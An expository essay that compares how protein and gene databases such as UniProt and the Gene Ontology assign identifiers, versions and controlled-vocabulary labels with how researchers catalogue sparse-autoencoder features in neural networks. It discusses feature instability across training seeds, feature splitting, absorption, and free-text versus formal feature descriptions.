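# Genome annotation databases as a model for cataloguing the features of neural networks

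## What gene databases and feature catalogues record

Genome annotation describes the functions of genes and proteins, such as digesting milk sugar or pumping sodium out of a cell. Biologists have kept these descriptions in public databases since the 1980s. The largest now cover well over a hundred million proteins, and nobody has tested the great majority of them in a laboratory. More recently, researchers who study the inside of neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind current AI, have begun similar work. They extract large numbers of internal "features" from a network and try to write down what each one stands for.

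Three words have the same meaning for gene databases and feature catalogues. An *annotation* is a recorded statement about what a gene, a protein or a network feature does. Its *label* is the term or phrase that names the function. An *entry* is the database record of one such object, with its identifier, labels and evidence.

### Genes, proteins and function

A gene is a stretch of DNA that encodes a working product, usually a protein and sometimes an RNA molecule. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the order of the amino acids is its sequence. Protein sequences are easy to obtain because a machine can read an organism's DNA, and software can then predict where the genes begin and end and use the genetic code to work out each protein's sequence. Finding out what a protein does is slow, because somebody has to purify it and test which reactions it speeds up, or disable its gene in a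 living cell and see what goes wrong.

*UniProt* (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024), an overview of the main public protein database, gives the entry for the human protein BLVRB as an example of curation. Biologists knew BLVRB as an enzyme that helps break down fetal heme, an iron-bearing compound, in the liver. A new study then showed that it also attaches a small chemical group to certain other proteins, including the insulin receptor, and so inhibits insulin signalling. The database's curators, who are trained to read evidence and write or check annotations, read the study and added the second function to the entry. More than 60 human entries already described this chemical change, but the enzymes responsible for it were largely unknown.

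Most annotations lack such an experiment and rely instead on *homology*, the descent of two genes from a common ancestor. If an untested protein has nearly the same sequence as a tested one, the two probably share an ancestor and therefore probably do similar work, so a curator or a program copies the tested protein's label to the untested one. Either inference can be wrong. The second can fail after a gene duplicates, because the spare copy can take on a new function while its sequence still looks much like the original.

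Biologists accept this risk because most proteins would otherwise have no label at all. In 2014 UniProt's staff wrote, in an earlier overview also titled *UniProt*, that for every protein characterised by experiment, many hundreds never would be. In *UniRule*, their 2020 description of the database's system of copying rules, they likewise wrote that most of the unreviewed records come from genome sequence alone, with no prospect that an experiment will establish the protein's function.

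### The databases and their sizes

The UniProt Knowledgebase has two sections. An expert curator has added and evaluated the contents of each Swiss-Prot entry, while programs write the annotations in TrEMBL, whose entries no curator has reviewed. UniProt (2026) counted 203,130,941 entries on 28 January 2026, of which 574,627 (0.28%) were in Swiss-Prot.

The reviewed share has risen since then because UniProt has been removing redundant proteins, many of them from near-identical strains of the same species. Since release 2026_02 it has kept mainly the proteins of "reference proteomes", the protein sets that best represent each species. *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt* (Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 43% fall in the number of proteins since release 2025_03. Using January's records, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and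 the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, classed about 141.1 million entries as ones that UniProt would keep. That figure puts the reviewed share at roughly 0.4%.

Swiss-Prot changes far more through revisions to existing entries than through the addition of new ones. It held 562,119 entries in early 2020 and 576,073 on 4 November 2026, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026). The November release added 332 sequences and revised the annotations of 506,048 entries.

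A reviewed Swiss-Prot entry can summarise computational predictions rather than experiments, provided that a curator has evaluated them. Each entry carries a grade for the evidence that the protein exists. Expasy lists 66.9% of entries as "inferred from homology" and 21.2% as having evidence at the protein level. These grades concern existence, not function, but they give some idea of how heavily even the reviewed section relies on similarity between proteins.

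TrEMBL gets its labels in bulk. A classification tool, InterPro, first sorts sequences into superfamilies, families and subfamilies. Rules then transfer experimentally verified annotations, such as a name, catalytic activity or location in the cell, from studied members of a group to unstudied ones. A second system derives its rules automatically. Bateman and colleagues report that one extension of it produced 9,141 new rules and 119,579,654 new predictions, or about 13,000 predictions per rule. For proteins named only "uncharacterized", UniProt has used a language model from Google Research that predicts a description directly from the amino acid sequence. By 2024 the model had named more than 28 million proteins.

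GenBank is an archive run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). Laboratories deposit DNA and RNA sequences there, often with their own protein translations and names, and curators don't evaluate each function label as they do in Swiss-Prot. The release of 15 August 2026 held 6.68 billion nucleotide records, according to NCBI's *GenBank Release 273.0 is Available!* (2026). The accompanying protein collection is NR, which NCBI's *2026 BLAST NEWS* (2026) describes as the non-redundant protein database. NR merges identical protein sequences from GenBank translations and other sources so that biologists can search them all at once.

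The Gene Ontology (GO) is a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of defined terms, for what gene products do, where in the cell they act and which larger processes they serve. The name also covers the annotations that people and programs make with these terms, each linking one gene product to one term. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025) reports that in July 2025 GO had 39,906 terms and 1,135,364 experimentally supported annotations from over 185,000 papers. The single extension of UniProt's automatic rules described above produced about a hundred times as many statements as GO has experimentally supported annotations, though the two counts cover slightly different kinds of statement.

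Most knowledge of gene function also comes from experiments on a small number of laboratory species (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2023, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023*). Even for humans, experimental annotations cover only 68% of protein-coding genes. Adding a reviewed set of annotations inferred from family trees of related genes raises the figure to 84%. The same method covers on average 49% of the genes in a bacterial genome and 35% in the genomes of archaea, single-celled organisms that many laboratories find hard to grow.

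### Features, dictionaries and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. Early researchers tried to describe networks one neuron at a time, but this mostly does not work, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known image network has a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

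Larger parts of a network are no better as units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, reports that attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, also respond to mixtures, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit.

One proposed cause of the mixtures is *superposition*. If a network has to track many more properties of its input than it has neurons, and only a few of those properties are present at once, it can give each property its own combination of neurons and tolerate some interference between the properties. Each combination is a direction in the space of possible activations. A *feature* is such a direction, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers treat as representing one thing.

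Training can favour a neuron with several meanings even without superposition, as a toy case from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the right word for A and splits its probability equally among three words for the other inputs. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. This loss is lower, so training favours the neuron that fires for both.

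A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the activations x of the original network and rewrites them as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature on the given input. Training penalises both the gap between x and the sum and the total amount of feature activity. The second penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero on any given input. Without it the problem would have no unique solution, because there are more features than activations. The set of features an autoencoder has learned is called its *dictionary*.

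Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons. The smallest dictionary had 512 features and the largest 131,072. Researchers choose the number of features before training, so catalogues of the same layer can differ greatly in size. The team published a browsable page for each feature in 90 dictionaries, with examples of text that activate the feature and the output words it makes more or less likely. An entry in a feature catalogue contains roughly this information, plus an identifier and a label.

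Features and other components also work together. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) treat a model as a graph, with internal components as nodes and flows of information as edges. A *circuit* is a part of that graph proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text.

Researchers usually test a circuit with activation patching. They run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, copy one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. A large recovery is evidence that the component matters. This evidence is weak on its own, because a different corrupted prompt or measure of recovery can change which components look important. A stricter test also requires that removing any single part of the circuit makes the circuit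 match the whole model less closely.

### Why the two tasks resemble each other

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. A feature catalogue collects the descriptions, and it can grow much faster than anyone checks them. At ten minutes per feature, one person would need about eleven working years to go through the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which covers one layer of a very small model.

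So researchers use a language model to describe the features. It reads examples of text on which a feature is active and writes a phrase that seems to fit them, called an *automatic explanation*. Like rule-based protein labels, these explanations take little human effort to produce, and a person may never look at them. It is easy to find a phrase that seems to fit, but the network may be doing something that no reader would guess. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a method that the researchers recognised only in retrospect.

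It is harder to say how often users in either field treat labels as facts, but we can see how they use them. The Gene Ontology Consortium describes GO as the standard tool for enrichment analysis, in which a biologist takes the genes that changed in an experiment and looks for GO terms that appear among them more often than expected by chance. The software counts a wrong label as much as a right one unless the user first filters by evidence. Biologists also use GO to rank candidate disease genes, and AI developers use it to train and check models. Bricken and colleagues foresee, among other uses for features, monitoring a network for the activation of a particular one, though an alert would be only as informative as the feature's label.

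Early interpretability work on single neurons borrowed from biology, following a neuroscience doctrine that treats the individual neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. Lan and colleagues make the clearest case for shared standards. They start with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues also warn of "interpretability illusions", explanations that look correct but fail basic checks, and call for common guidelines and a shared platform for review.

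The precedents cited include MIAME, a biological convention from 2001 that sets out the minimum a laboratory has to report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it. Such experiments measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The other precedents are GRADE, a medical framework for rating the certainty of evidence, and a set of programming rules for safety-critical software. MIAME covers the report of a single experiment, while Swiss-Prot and GO later turn many such reports into function labels and keep the labels up to date. Treating these databases as a precedent for feature catalogues is therefore an inference that goes a step beyond the example of MIAME.

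## Deciding what counts as one entry

A function label is useful only if readers can tell which object it describes. Gene databases therefore start by giving each object an identifier that stays the same even when the rest of its entry changes.

### Accession numbers and versions

In UniProt the identifier is an accession number. The sample entry in UniProt's *User Manual* (2025) is for granzyme A, an enzyme that human immune cells use to kill other cells. Curators may change the entry's readable name, GRAA_HUMAN, to keep related names consistent, but they keep its accession number, P12544. The entry dates from October 1989. By December 2019 its amino acid sequence had changed once (to version 2), while curators and programs had revised the entry as a whole almost 200 times (to version 199). The UniSave archive holds every version, so a reader can find out when a particular annotation appeared.

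Sometimes two entries turn out to describe the same protein. Curators then merge them and keep both accession numbers, one as the primary number that papers should cite and the other as a secondary number. Entry P12544, for example, has two secondary numbers. When curators split an entry, which is rare, each resulting entry gets a new primary number and keeps the old one as a secondary number.

An old citation can become ambiguous after the entry it refers to is split. *iRefIndex* combines protein interaction records from several databases. When its software finds an outdated UniProt number, it searches for current entries that list the number as a secondary. If several entries with different sequences match, the software needs the sequence from the original interaction record to choose between them. An identifier is therefore safer when stored with a copy of the data that defines the object.

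NCBI adds the version to the accession number. *POPcorn*, a description of a maize data service, gives the example of AF448416, a maize DNA sequence. AF448416.1 is the first version and AF448416.2 would be the second, while the number without a suffix always refers to the latest. miRBase, a database of very short regulatory RNAs called microRNAs, had accession numbers without versions, although its sequences changed between releases. *miRBase Tracker* reports that, as a result, 69 of 100 articles checked by hand did not identify the sequences of all the microRNAs studied.

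According to *RNAcentral in 2026*, the gene identifiers in RNAcentral, a database of RNAs that do not encode proteins, include a hash followed by a version number. The hash is a short code computed from the gene's coordinates, its chromosome and the genome assembly (the organism's reconstructed DNA sequence), and in practice it differs whenever any of these differ. The version number rises by one with any change to the gene.

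Correcting a protein's sequence can also undermine a label, because the label's evidence may concern a part of the protein that the corrected sequence lacks. GO's curators therefore review manual annotations when a gene product's sequence changes substantially, as *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* explains. The automatic annotation programs run again at every release.

Record-keeping is much weaker for the genome files from which many gene records derive. In *Genome assemblies and annotations are not static and need support for tracking*, Dimonaco, Clare and Vickers (2026) complain that research groups update assemblies and gene predictions without systematically recording what they changed. A gene called "gene001" in one version may become "gene042" in the next merely because the software numbered the genes in a different order. Standard file-comparison software would then report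 that one gene had vanished and another had appeared.

### Why analyses must cite a release

The contents of a whole database can also change between releases. Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) lists 8,883,119 annotations for 1,703,116 gene products in 5,557 species. Its notice for the June release, *Important* (2026), lists 14,736,040 annotations for 1,750,636 gene products in 171 species.

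The total number of annotations in the Gene Ontology (GO) grew by two thirds in three months, probably more because GO changed what it includes than because biologists made new discoveries. The June release reorganised the annotation files, the number of gene products rose by only 3%, and the count no longer included 97% of the species. The two totals are therefore not comparable, and the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

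UniProt's count also changed abruptly, but it fell. *The European Bioinformatics Institute in 2016* reports that release 2015_04 cut the database from 92 million sequences to 47 million by removing near-identical bacterial proteomes, which remained available in a separate archive.

GO asks users to cite the release version whenever they publish an analysis, and it archives old releases so that others can repeat the work. What to cite depends on the database. According to a comparison in *Identifiers for the 21st century*, UniProt and NCBI's reference sequence collection assign versions to individual records, while the genome database Ensembl mainly assigns them to whole releases.

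### Features that depend on the training run

This bookkeeping assumes that each entry describes something that exists outside the database. If every copy of UniProt vanished, a laboratory could sequence human DNA again and find the granzyme A gene. A feature is a direction that one autoencoder learned in one training run, and nobody has established that it has the same independent existence. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) draws a similar contrast between neurons, which are part of the model, and features, which are learned approximations of it.

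Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much an autoencoder's features depend on the training run. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

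The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one need not correspond to feature 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore used an algorithm that pairs every feature in the first dictionary with a different feature in the second to maximize total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They ran the pairing once on the encoder directions, which detect features in the network's activity, and once on the decoder directions, which rebuild the activity from those features. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

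Only 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%. Training more autoencoders on Pythia reduced the number of unmatched features slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted the feature's activity. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, so a catalogue built from that second run would have had no entry for those country names.

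Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less bleak picture. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights, and calculated a reappearance rate for each feature in a chosen dictionary:

reappearance rate = (number of other dictionaries with a decoder direction at cosine 0.7 or more) ÷ 95

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The higher agreement doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, because the model was different, the dictionaries were half the size, and the test didn't use encoder directions.

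The unstable features also mattered less. They were active less often, and their explanations more often concerned fragments of words. Removing many of them did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, while removing far fewer stable features did much more harm.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that such features fail to reappear because several of them may lie in a small shared region, called a subspace, which different autoencoders find but divide up differently. In the same way, many different pairs of arrows drawn on a sheet of paper can define the sheet. In an artificial test with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a plane, the autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The unstable features of GPT-2 also occupied regions that other runs reproduced. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not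 prove that every unstable feature arises this way. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, similarly treats dictionaries that barely match (an average cosine of about 0.35) as different but equally valid ways to divide the same activity.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of text with one of the same size trained on 500 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Yet the dictionaries trained on less text rebuilt the network's activity nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. A good reconstruction score is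 therefore poor evidence that two autoencoders have found the same features.

### Ways to make features more stable

The proportion of stable features depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the original design, which penalises the total amount of feature activity, produced 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones. The TopK design, which allows only a fixed number of active features at a time, produced 52% stable features. However, the original design accounted for less of the variation in the network's activity, at 83% compared with 89% for TopK.

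Researchers pooled features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and started a new autoencoder from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the network's activity almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder, but this method requires training several autoencoders to get one catalogue. Training a single autoencoder for longer didn't eliminate unstable features. Their share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

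*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) takes another approach, constraining the autoencoder's weights during training. It excludes features whose encoder and decoder directions barely agree, so its stability figures may not be based on the same features as other studies' figures.

### Splitting, combination and absorption

Even with a fixed seed, a researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This *feature splitting* looks like the splitting of a UniProt entry, but curators split an entry because it wrongly combined different proteins, whereas the single base64 feature and the three that replaced it can all correctly describe their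 own dictionaries.

A large dictionary would be a more detailed version of a small one if splitting were the only effect of size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features and two from Gemma 2 2B. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

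They first inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction, which meant they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated something already there. The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest.

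They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary to see whether those directions were combinations of simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

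The penalty on activity favours combining concepts in large dictionaries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The nine-feature dictionary scores better on sparsity even though it contains no new information. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they did not test the largest dictionaries.

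*Absorption* is harder to notice, because the feature seems to have a clear meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B in which feature 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Another feature, 1085, is active on "short" and also carries the information about its first letter. When the researchers switched off 1085, the model's preference for the right letter fell sharply, but switching it off had little effect if they first removed its "starts with S" component.

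Here too the cause is the pressure for sparsity, which penalizes one active feature for "short" less than two. In an artificial test, an autoencoder recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only in the presence of another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. Tian and colleagues found a related decline when they had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. The larger the dictionary, the less often the new texts activated the feature.

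Two dictionaries could therefore each contain a feature labelled "starts with S", yet the two features could miss different words, so the label cannot serve as the identifier.

### What a feature's identifier should contain

The scheme below is inferred from these experiments and from the practice of gene databases. Its example is Chanin and colleagues' feature 6510, which comes from a dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind.

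| Part | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Gemma-2-2B, with a hash of its weights | Further training can change the activity that the feature describes |
| Location | Layer 3, residual stream (the activity passed from layer to layer) | Each location has its own dictionaries |
| Dictionary | Gemma Scope, about 16,000 features, on average 59 active at once, with a hash of the file | Another size, type or seed gives other features |
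| Index | 6510 | The number has a meaning only within that file |
| Training record | Text used, amount, order and seed | Another team needs it to repeat the run |

The random seed used to initialise an autoencoder is easy to overlook. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's researchers that every Gemma Scope autoencoder had started from the same seed. They suspect this helped another team find matching features in neighbouring layers.

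Anyone with the first four parts and the files themselves can recompute the feature's activity on any text. Features are easier to specify exactly than genes, because every copy of a dictionary file is the same, while gene sequences vary between individuals. The entry for granzyme A, for example, records a variant at position 121.

An identifier doesn't guarantee that the feature would appear in another training run, stands for a single concept, or has a counterpart in the next version of the model. Version numbers are therefore a poor fit. Version 2 of the granzyme A sequence still belongs to granzyme A, but feature 6510 in a dictionary retrained from another seed would probably have nothing to do with words that start with S. A new dictionary should get new identifiers, with links to the closest features in the old one and both cosines stated. Whether to copy a label from one linked feature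 to the other is a separate decision.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend that researchers explicitly check reproducibility whenever they treat individual features as scientific objects. A catalogue could go further and list each feature's reappearance rate in its entry, with the number of autoencoders used to calculate it. Features with low rates might be better catalogued in a joint entry for the subspace they share. Gerasimov and colleagues do not propose such entries, and they leave open how to recover identifiable individual features within a subspace.

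## Describing function in a controlled vocabulary

An identifier specifies which object an entry describes. The label must name the object's function in words that people and software will interpret the same way. Early gene databases used ordinary phrases, but as du Plessis, Škunca and Dessimoz explained in *The what, where, how and why of gene ontology* (2011), these were too vague and too hard to search or compare. Number codes, such as the four-part code still used for enzymes, could not express enough about function. Biologists began the Gene Ontology in 1998.

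### Terms and their three aspects

Each GO term has an identifier, a name and a written definition. GO:0005739, for example, is "mitochondrion", the compartment in which cells release energy from food. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Gene Ontology overview*, terms can also have synonyms, each marked with how closely it matches the term. "Ornithine cycle" is an exact synonym of "urea cycle", while "cell division" is a broader synonym of "cytokinesis". A curator can therefore find the official term by searching for the words used in a research paper.

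Curators use a term's definition to decide whether it applies. *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation* (Balakrishnan, Harris and colleagues, 2013) warns them not to rely on the name alone. Suppose a paper's introduction calls a protein a transcription factor, meaning that it controls whether cells read a gene, but the experiments show only that it binds DNA. The curator should then choose "sequence-specific DNA binding".

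GO divides its terms into three aspects, and COX7C, a small human protein, has terms from all three. The protein is part of cytochrome c oxidase, the enzyme complex that passes electrons to oxygen in the last step of respiration.

| Aspect | What it covers | A term for COX7C |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | An activity at the level of molecules | Cytochrome-c oxidase activity |
| Cellular component | The place where the activity happens | Mitochondrial inner membrane |
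| Biological process | The larger process that the activity serves | Mitochondrial electron transport, cytochrome c to oxygen |

Different experiments usually support each aspect. An enzyme assay can show a gene product's function, microscopy can show its location, and disabling the gene can show which process it is involved in. Many genes therefore have labels in one aspect and none in another. In GO's reviewed set for human genes, only 47% of protein-coding genes have labels in all three aspects.

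### What one label implies

The two most important relations between terms are *is_a*, which links a type to a broader type, and *part_of*, which links a part to its whole. Tyrosine kinase activity *is_a* kinase activity, and the mitochondrial inner membrane is *part_of* the mitochondrion. Labelling a gene product with a specific term therefore implies all the terms above it along these relations. Software can count COX7C among the proteins of the mitochondrion even if no curator recorded that label.

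This works because GO's editors add a *part_of* relation only where the part always belongs to the whole. Other relations don't allow the same step. For example, a protein may help to regulate glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar, without taking part in it, as the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Relations in the Gene Ontology* points out.

A term can have several parents, so GO is a graph and not a simple tree. "Hexose biosynthetic process", the making of six-carbon sugars, sits below both "hexose metabolic process" and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process". Some branches also have more levels than others, which makes the number of steps from the top a poor guide to how specific a term is. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a better measure, the information content of a term c:

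IC(c) = −log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an annotation falls on c or on a term below it. The top term has a probability of 1 and an information content of 0. With logarithms to base 2, a term that covers one annotation in 1,024 has an information content of 10 bits.

Curators should choose the most specific term that the evidence supports. If a paper's experiments show that a protein transports the amino acids serine and threonine, the protein gets labels for those two only, even if the paper also suggests that it can carry any amino acid.

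Curators can also use the qualifier NOT to record in GO that a gene product lacks a function. The worm *C. elegans* has a protein very similar to a human enzyme, leukotriene A4 hydrolase, but experiments showed that the worm protein lacks the enzyme's activity. Curators recorded this because anyone who relied on similarity would expect the opposite. An inconclusive experiment is not enough to justify a NOT label.

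A negative (NOT) label for a term also applies to the more specific terms below it. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Introduction to GO annotations*, a protein without protein kinase activity also lacks every specific kind of it, such as protein tyrosine kinase activity. Software can therefore find contradictions between labels for different terms, such as a positive label for protein tyrosine kinase activity and a NOT label for protein kinase activity on the same protein. GO may keep both a positive and a NOT label when published experiments disagree.

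A gene without a label for a function may still have that function, since curators may not have reached the gene yet. When a curator has searched the literature and found no evidence of a function, they label the gene with the top term of the aspect and a code for "no data". Users can then distinguish a gene that nobody has looked up from one whose function is unknown.

GO has almost 40,000 terms, which is too many for an overview of a genome, so it also publishes subsets of them, sometimes called "slims". Because each label implies the broader terms above it, software can group thousands of specific labels under a few broad headings. GO now has separate subsets for groups such as insects, plants, viruses and bacteria.

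### The cost of upkeep

In July 2025, the Gene Ontology (GO) had 25,699 terms for biological processes, 10,155 for molecular functions and 4,052 for cellular components. Its editors had added 768 terms and retired 4,173 in less than three years, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*.

The Gene Ontology (GO) editors retired terms for several reasons. Some terms, such as "negative regulation of necrotic cell death", described the result of disturbing a gene rather than its normal role. "Histone H2A acetylation" was listed as a process, although it is a single chemical activity and belongs under molecular function. Other terms covered only a fragment of a reaction, or named a substance that no known enzyme acts on in a living organism. The editors also retired long compound terms that GO's causal models can now express by linking simpler ones. A retired term keeps its identifier,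 with a note of the reason and, where possible, a replacement.

A change to the terms for histones shows why this work takes so much labour. Histones are the proteins around which DNA winds, and cells attach small chemical groups to them to control gene activity. GO had terms such as "methylated histone binding", which recorded that a protein binds a marked histone but not what it does there. Some proteins add the mark ("writers"), some remove it ("erasers"), and others recognise it and link it to other molecules ("readers"). The editors created separate terms for these activities and retired the binding terms. Curators then had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand, because the old terms lacked the information a program would need to choose the new ones.

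For many years GO grew mainly when curators requested terms for findings that no existing term fitted. These requests are now less frequent because the vocabulary is reasonably complete in most areas of biology. Over the last five years the editors have put more effort into reviewing the vocabulary from the top down, often working through a whole branch at a time with specialists in the subject. They remove terms that are redundant, imprecise or rarely used. Users had often complained that enrichment analysis returned long lists of similar terms.

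Language models have been of limited help so far. In one evaluation, some of the definitions they wrote for new terms seemed plausible but were subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. GO is now testing an AI agent that researches and drafts terms, while conventional software validates the changes.

Curators may choose different terms even with a good vocabulary. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite a study that found considerable variation between GO curators and could not explain it by the curators' education or experience. In response, GO has curators annotate the same papers, compare their choices and agree on the best ones.

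### Free-text labels for features

Feature catalogues have mostly moved away from fixed vocabularies. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes how researchers once tested networks for concepts on a predefined list and now have a language model write a free description of each component. These descriptions are often too broad, and they vary with the prompt and the model that writes them. Feldhus and Kopf recommend building a benchmark of components with agreed descriptions.

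Synonyms are one difficulty. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists similar features from three dictionaries side by side. The labels in one row are "rental and leasing concepts", "rental housing concepts" and "references to real estate and related terminology". We can't tell from the wording alone whether these are three names for one function or three functions that overlap.

Labels also vary in their level of detail. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature whose activity always peaks on the word "forever". Its label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, is "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The study's method produced the label "forever".

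Such differences make features hard to count. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 hand-labelled features from two language models and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" applied to 101 features across 18 layers, "plural animate nouns" to another 36 and "plural inanimate nouns" to 19. A search for the exact label "plural nouns" finds 101 features, but with *is_a* relations it would find at least 156. The same data contain "promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9), and someone would have to decide whether these mean the same before counting them together.

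McCann treats sharing a label as a fault in itself, because a label that fits 101 features doesn't identify any one of them. One proposed remedy is to divide an explanation's score by the number of features that share it. A gene database would not need that penalty. Many proteins share the label "protein kinase activity", and biologists want them to, since accession numbers already distinguish the proteins.

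A more serious problem is that a catalogue loses detail if it keeps only the short labels. The researchers had added notes to some of the features labelled "plural nouns", for example that one was active in algebra and another in several languages. Of the 70 features with notes in the whole collection, 39 had a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". GO curators can record such details in an extension to the label, for example the type of cell in which a protein has the function.

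Free-text labels also have no counterpart to GO's NOT qualifier. Feature 6510, the example in the previous section, responds to most words that start with S but not to "short". With the qualifier, its entry could contain both "starts with S" and NOT "short". This is an extrapolation from GO, not a proposal from the literature on features.

Borrowing *is_a* would need more care, because a general label means something different for a feature. A protein with "tyrosine kinase activity" also has "kinase activity", even if it acts only on tyrosine. But researchers usually test an explanation such as "animals" by checking whether the feature is active on texts about animals in general, and a feature that responds only to dogs would often fail. For a label to imply the terms above it, "animals" would have to mean "responds to at least one kind of animal", and the entry would need to record separately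 which kinds.

### Attempts at a shared language for features

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) comes closer to a controlled vocabulary by introducing a formal language for feature descriptions. A description can specify an exact string ("color"), any form of a word ("colors", "coloring") or any member of a category ("red", "blue"). It can also combine these in sequence, list them as alternatives, or limit them to a context, so that "green" matches in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". The researchers examined thousands of features by hand and extended the language until it could describe all of them.

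One language model then described 100 features per layer from three dictionaries, both in the formal language and with two free-text methods. The formal descriptions were about as accurate as the free-text ones. In a smaller test on GPT-2, the model described each feature several times, each time from a different random sample of the texts that activate it. Its descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time in the formal language, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the free-text methods. The formal descriptions also made it possible to compare whole layers. Those for later layers contained more elements on average, and more of the elements were categories.

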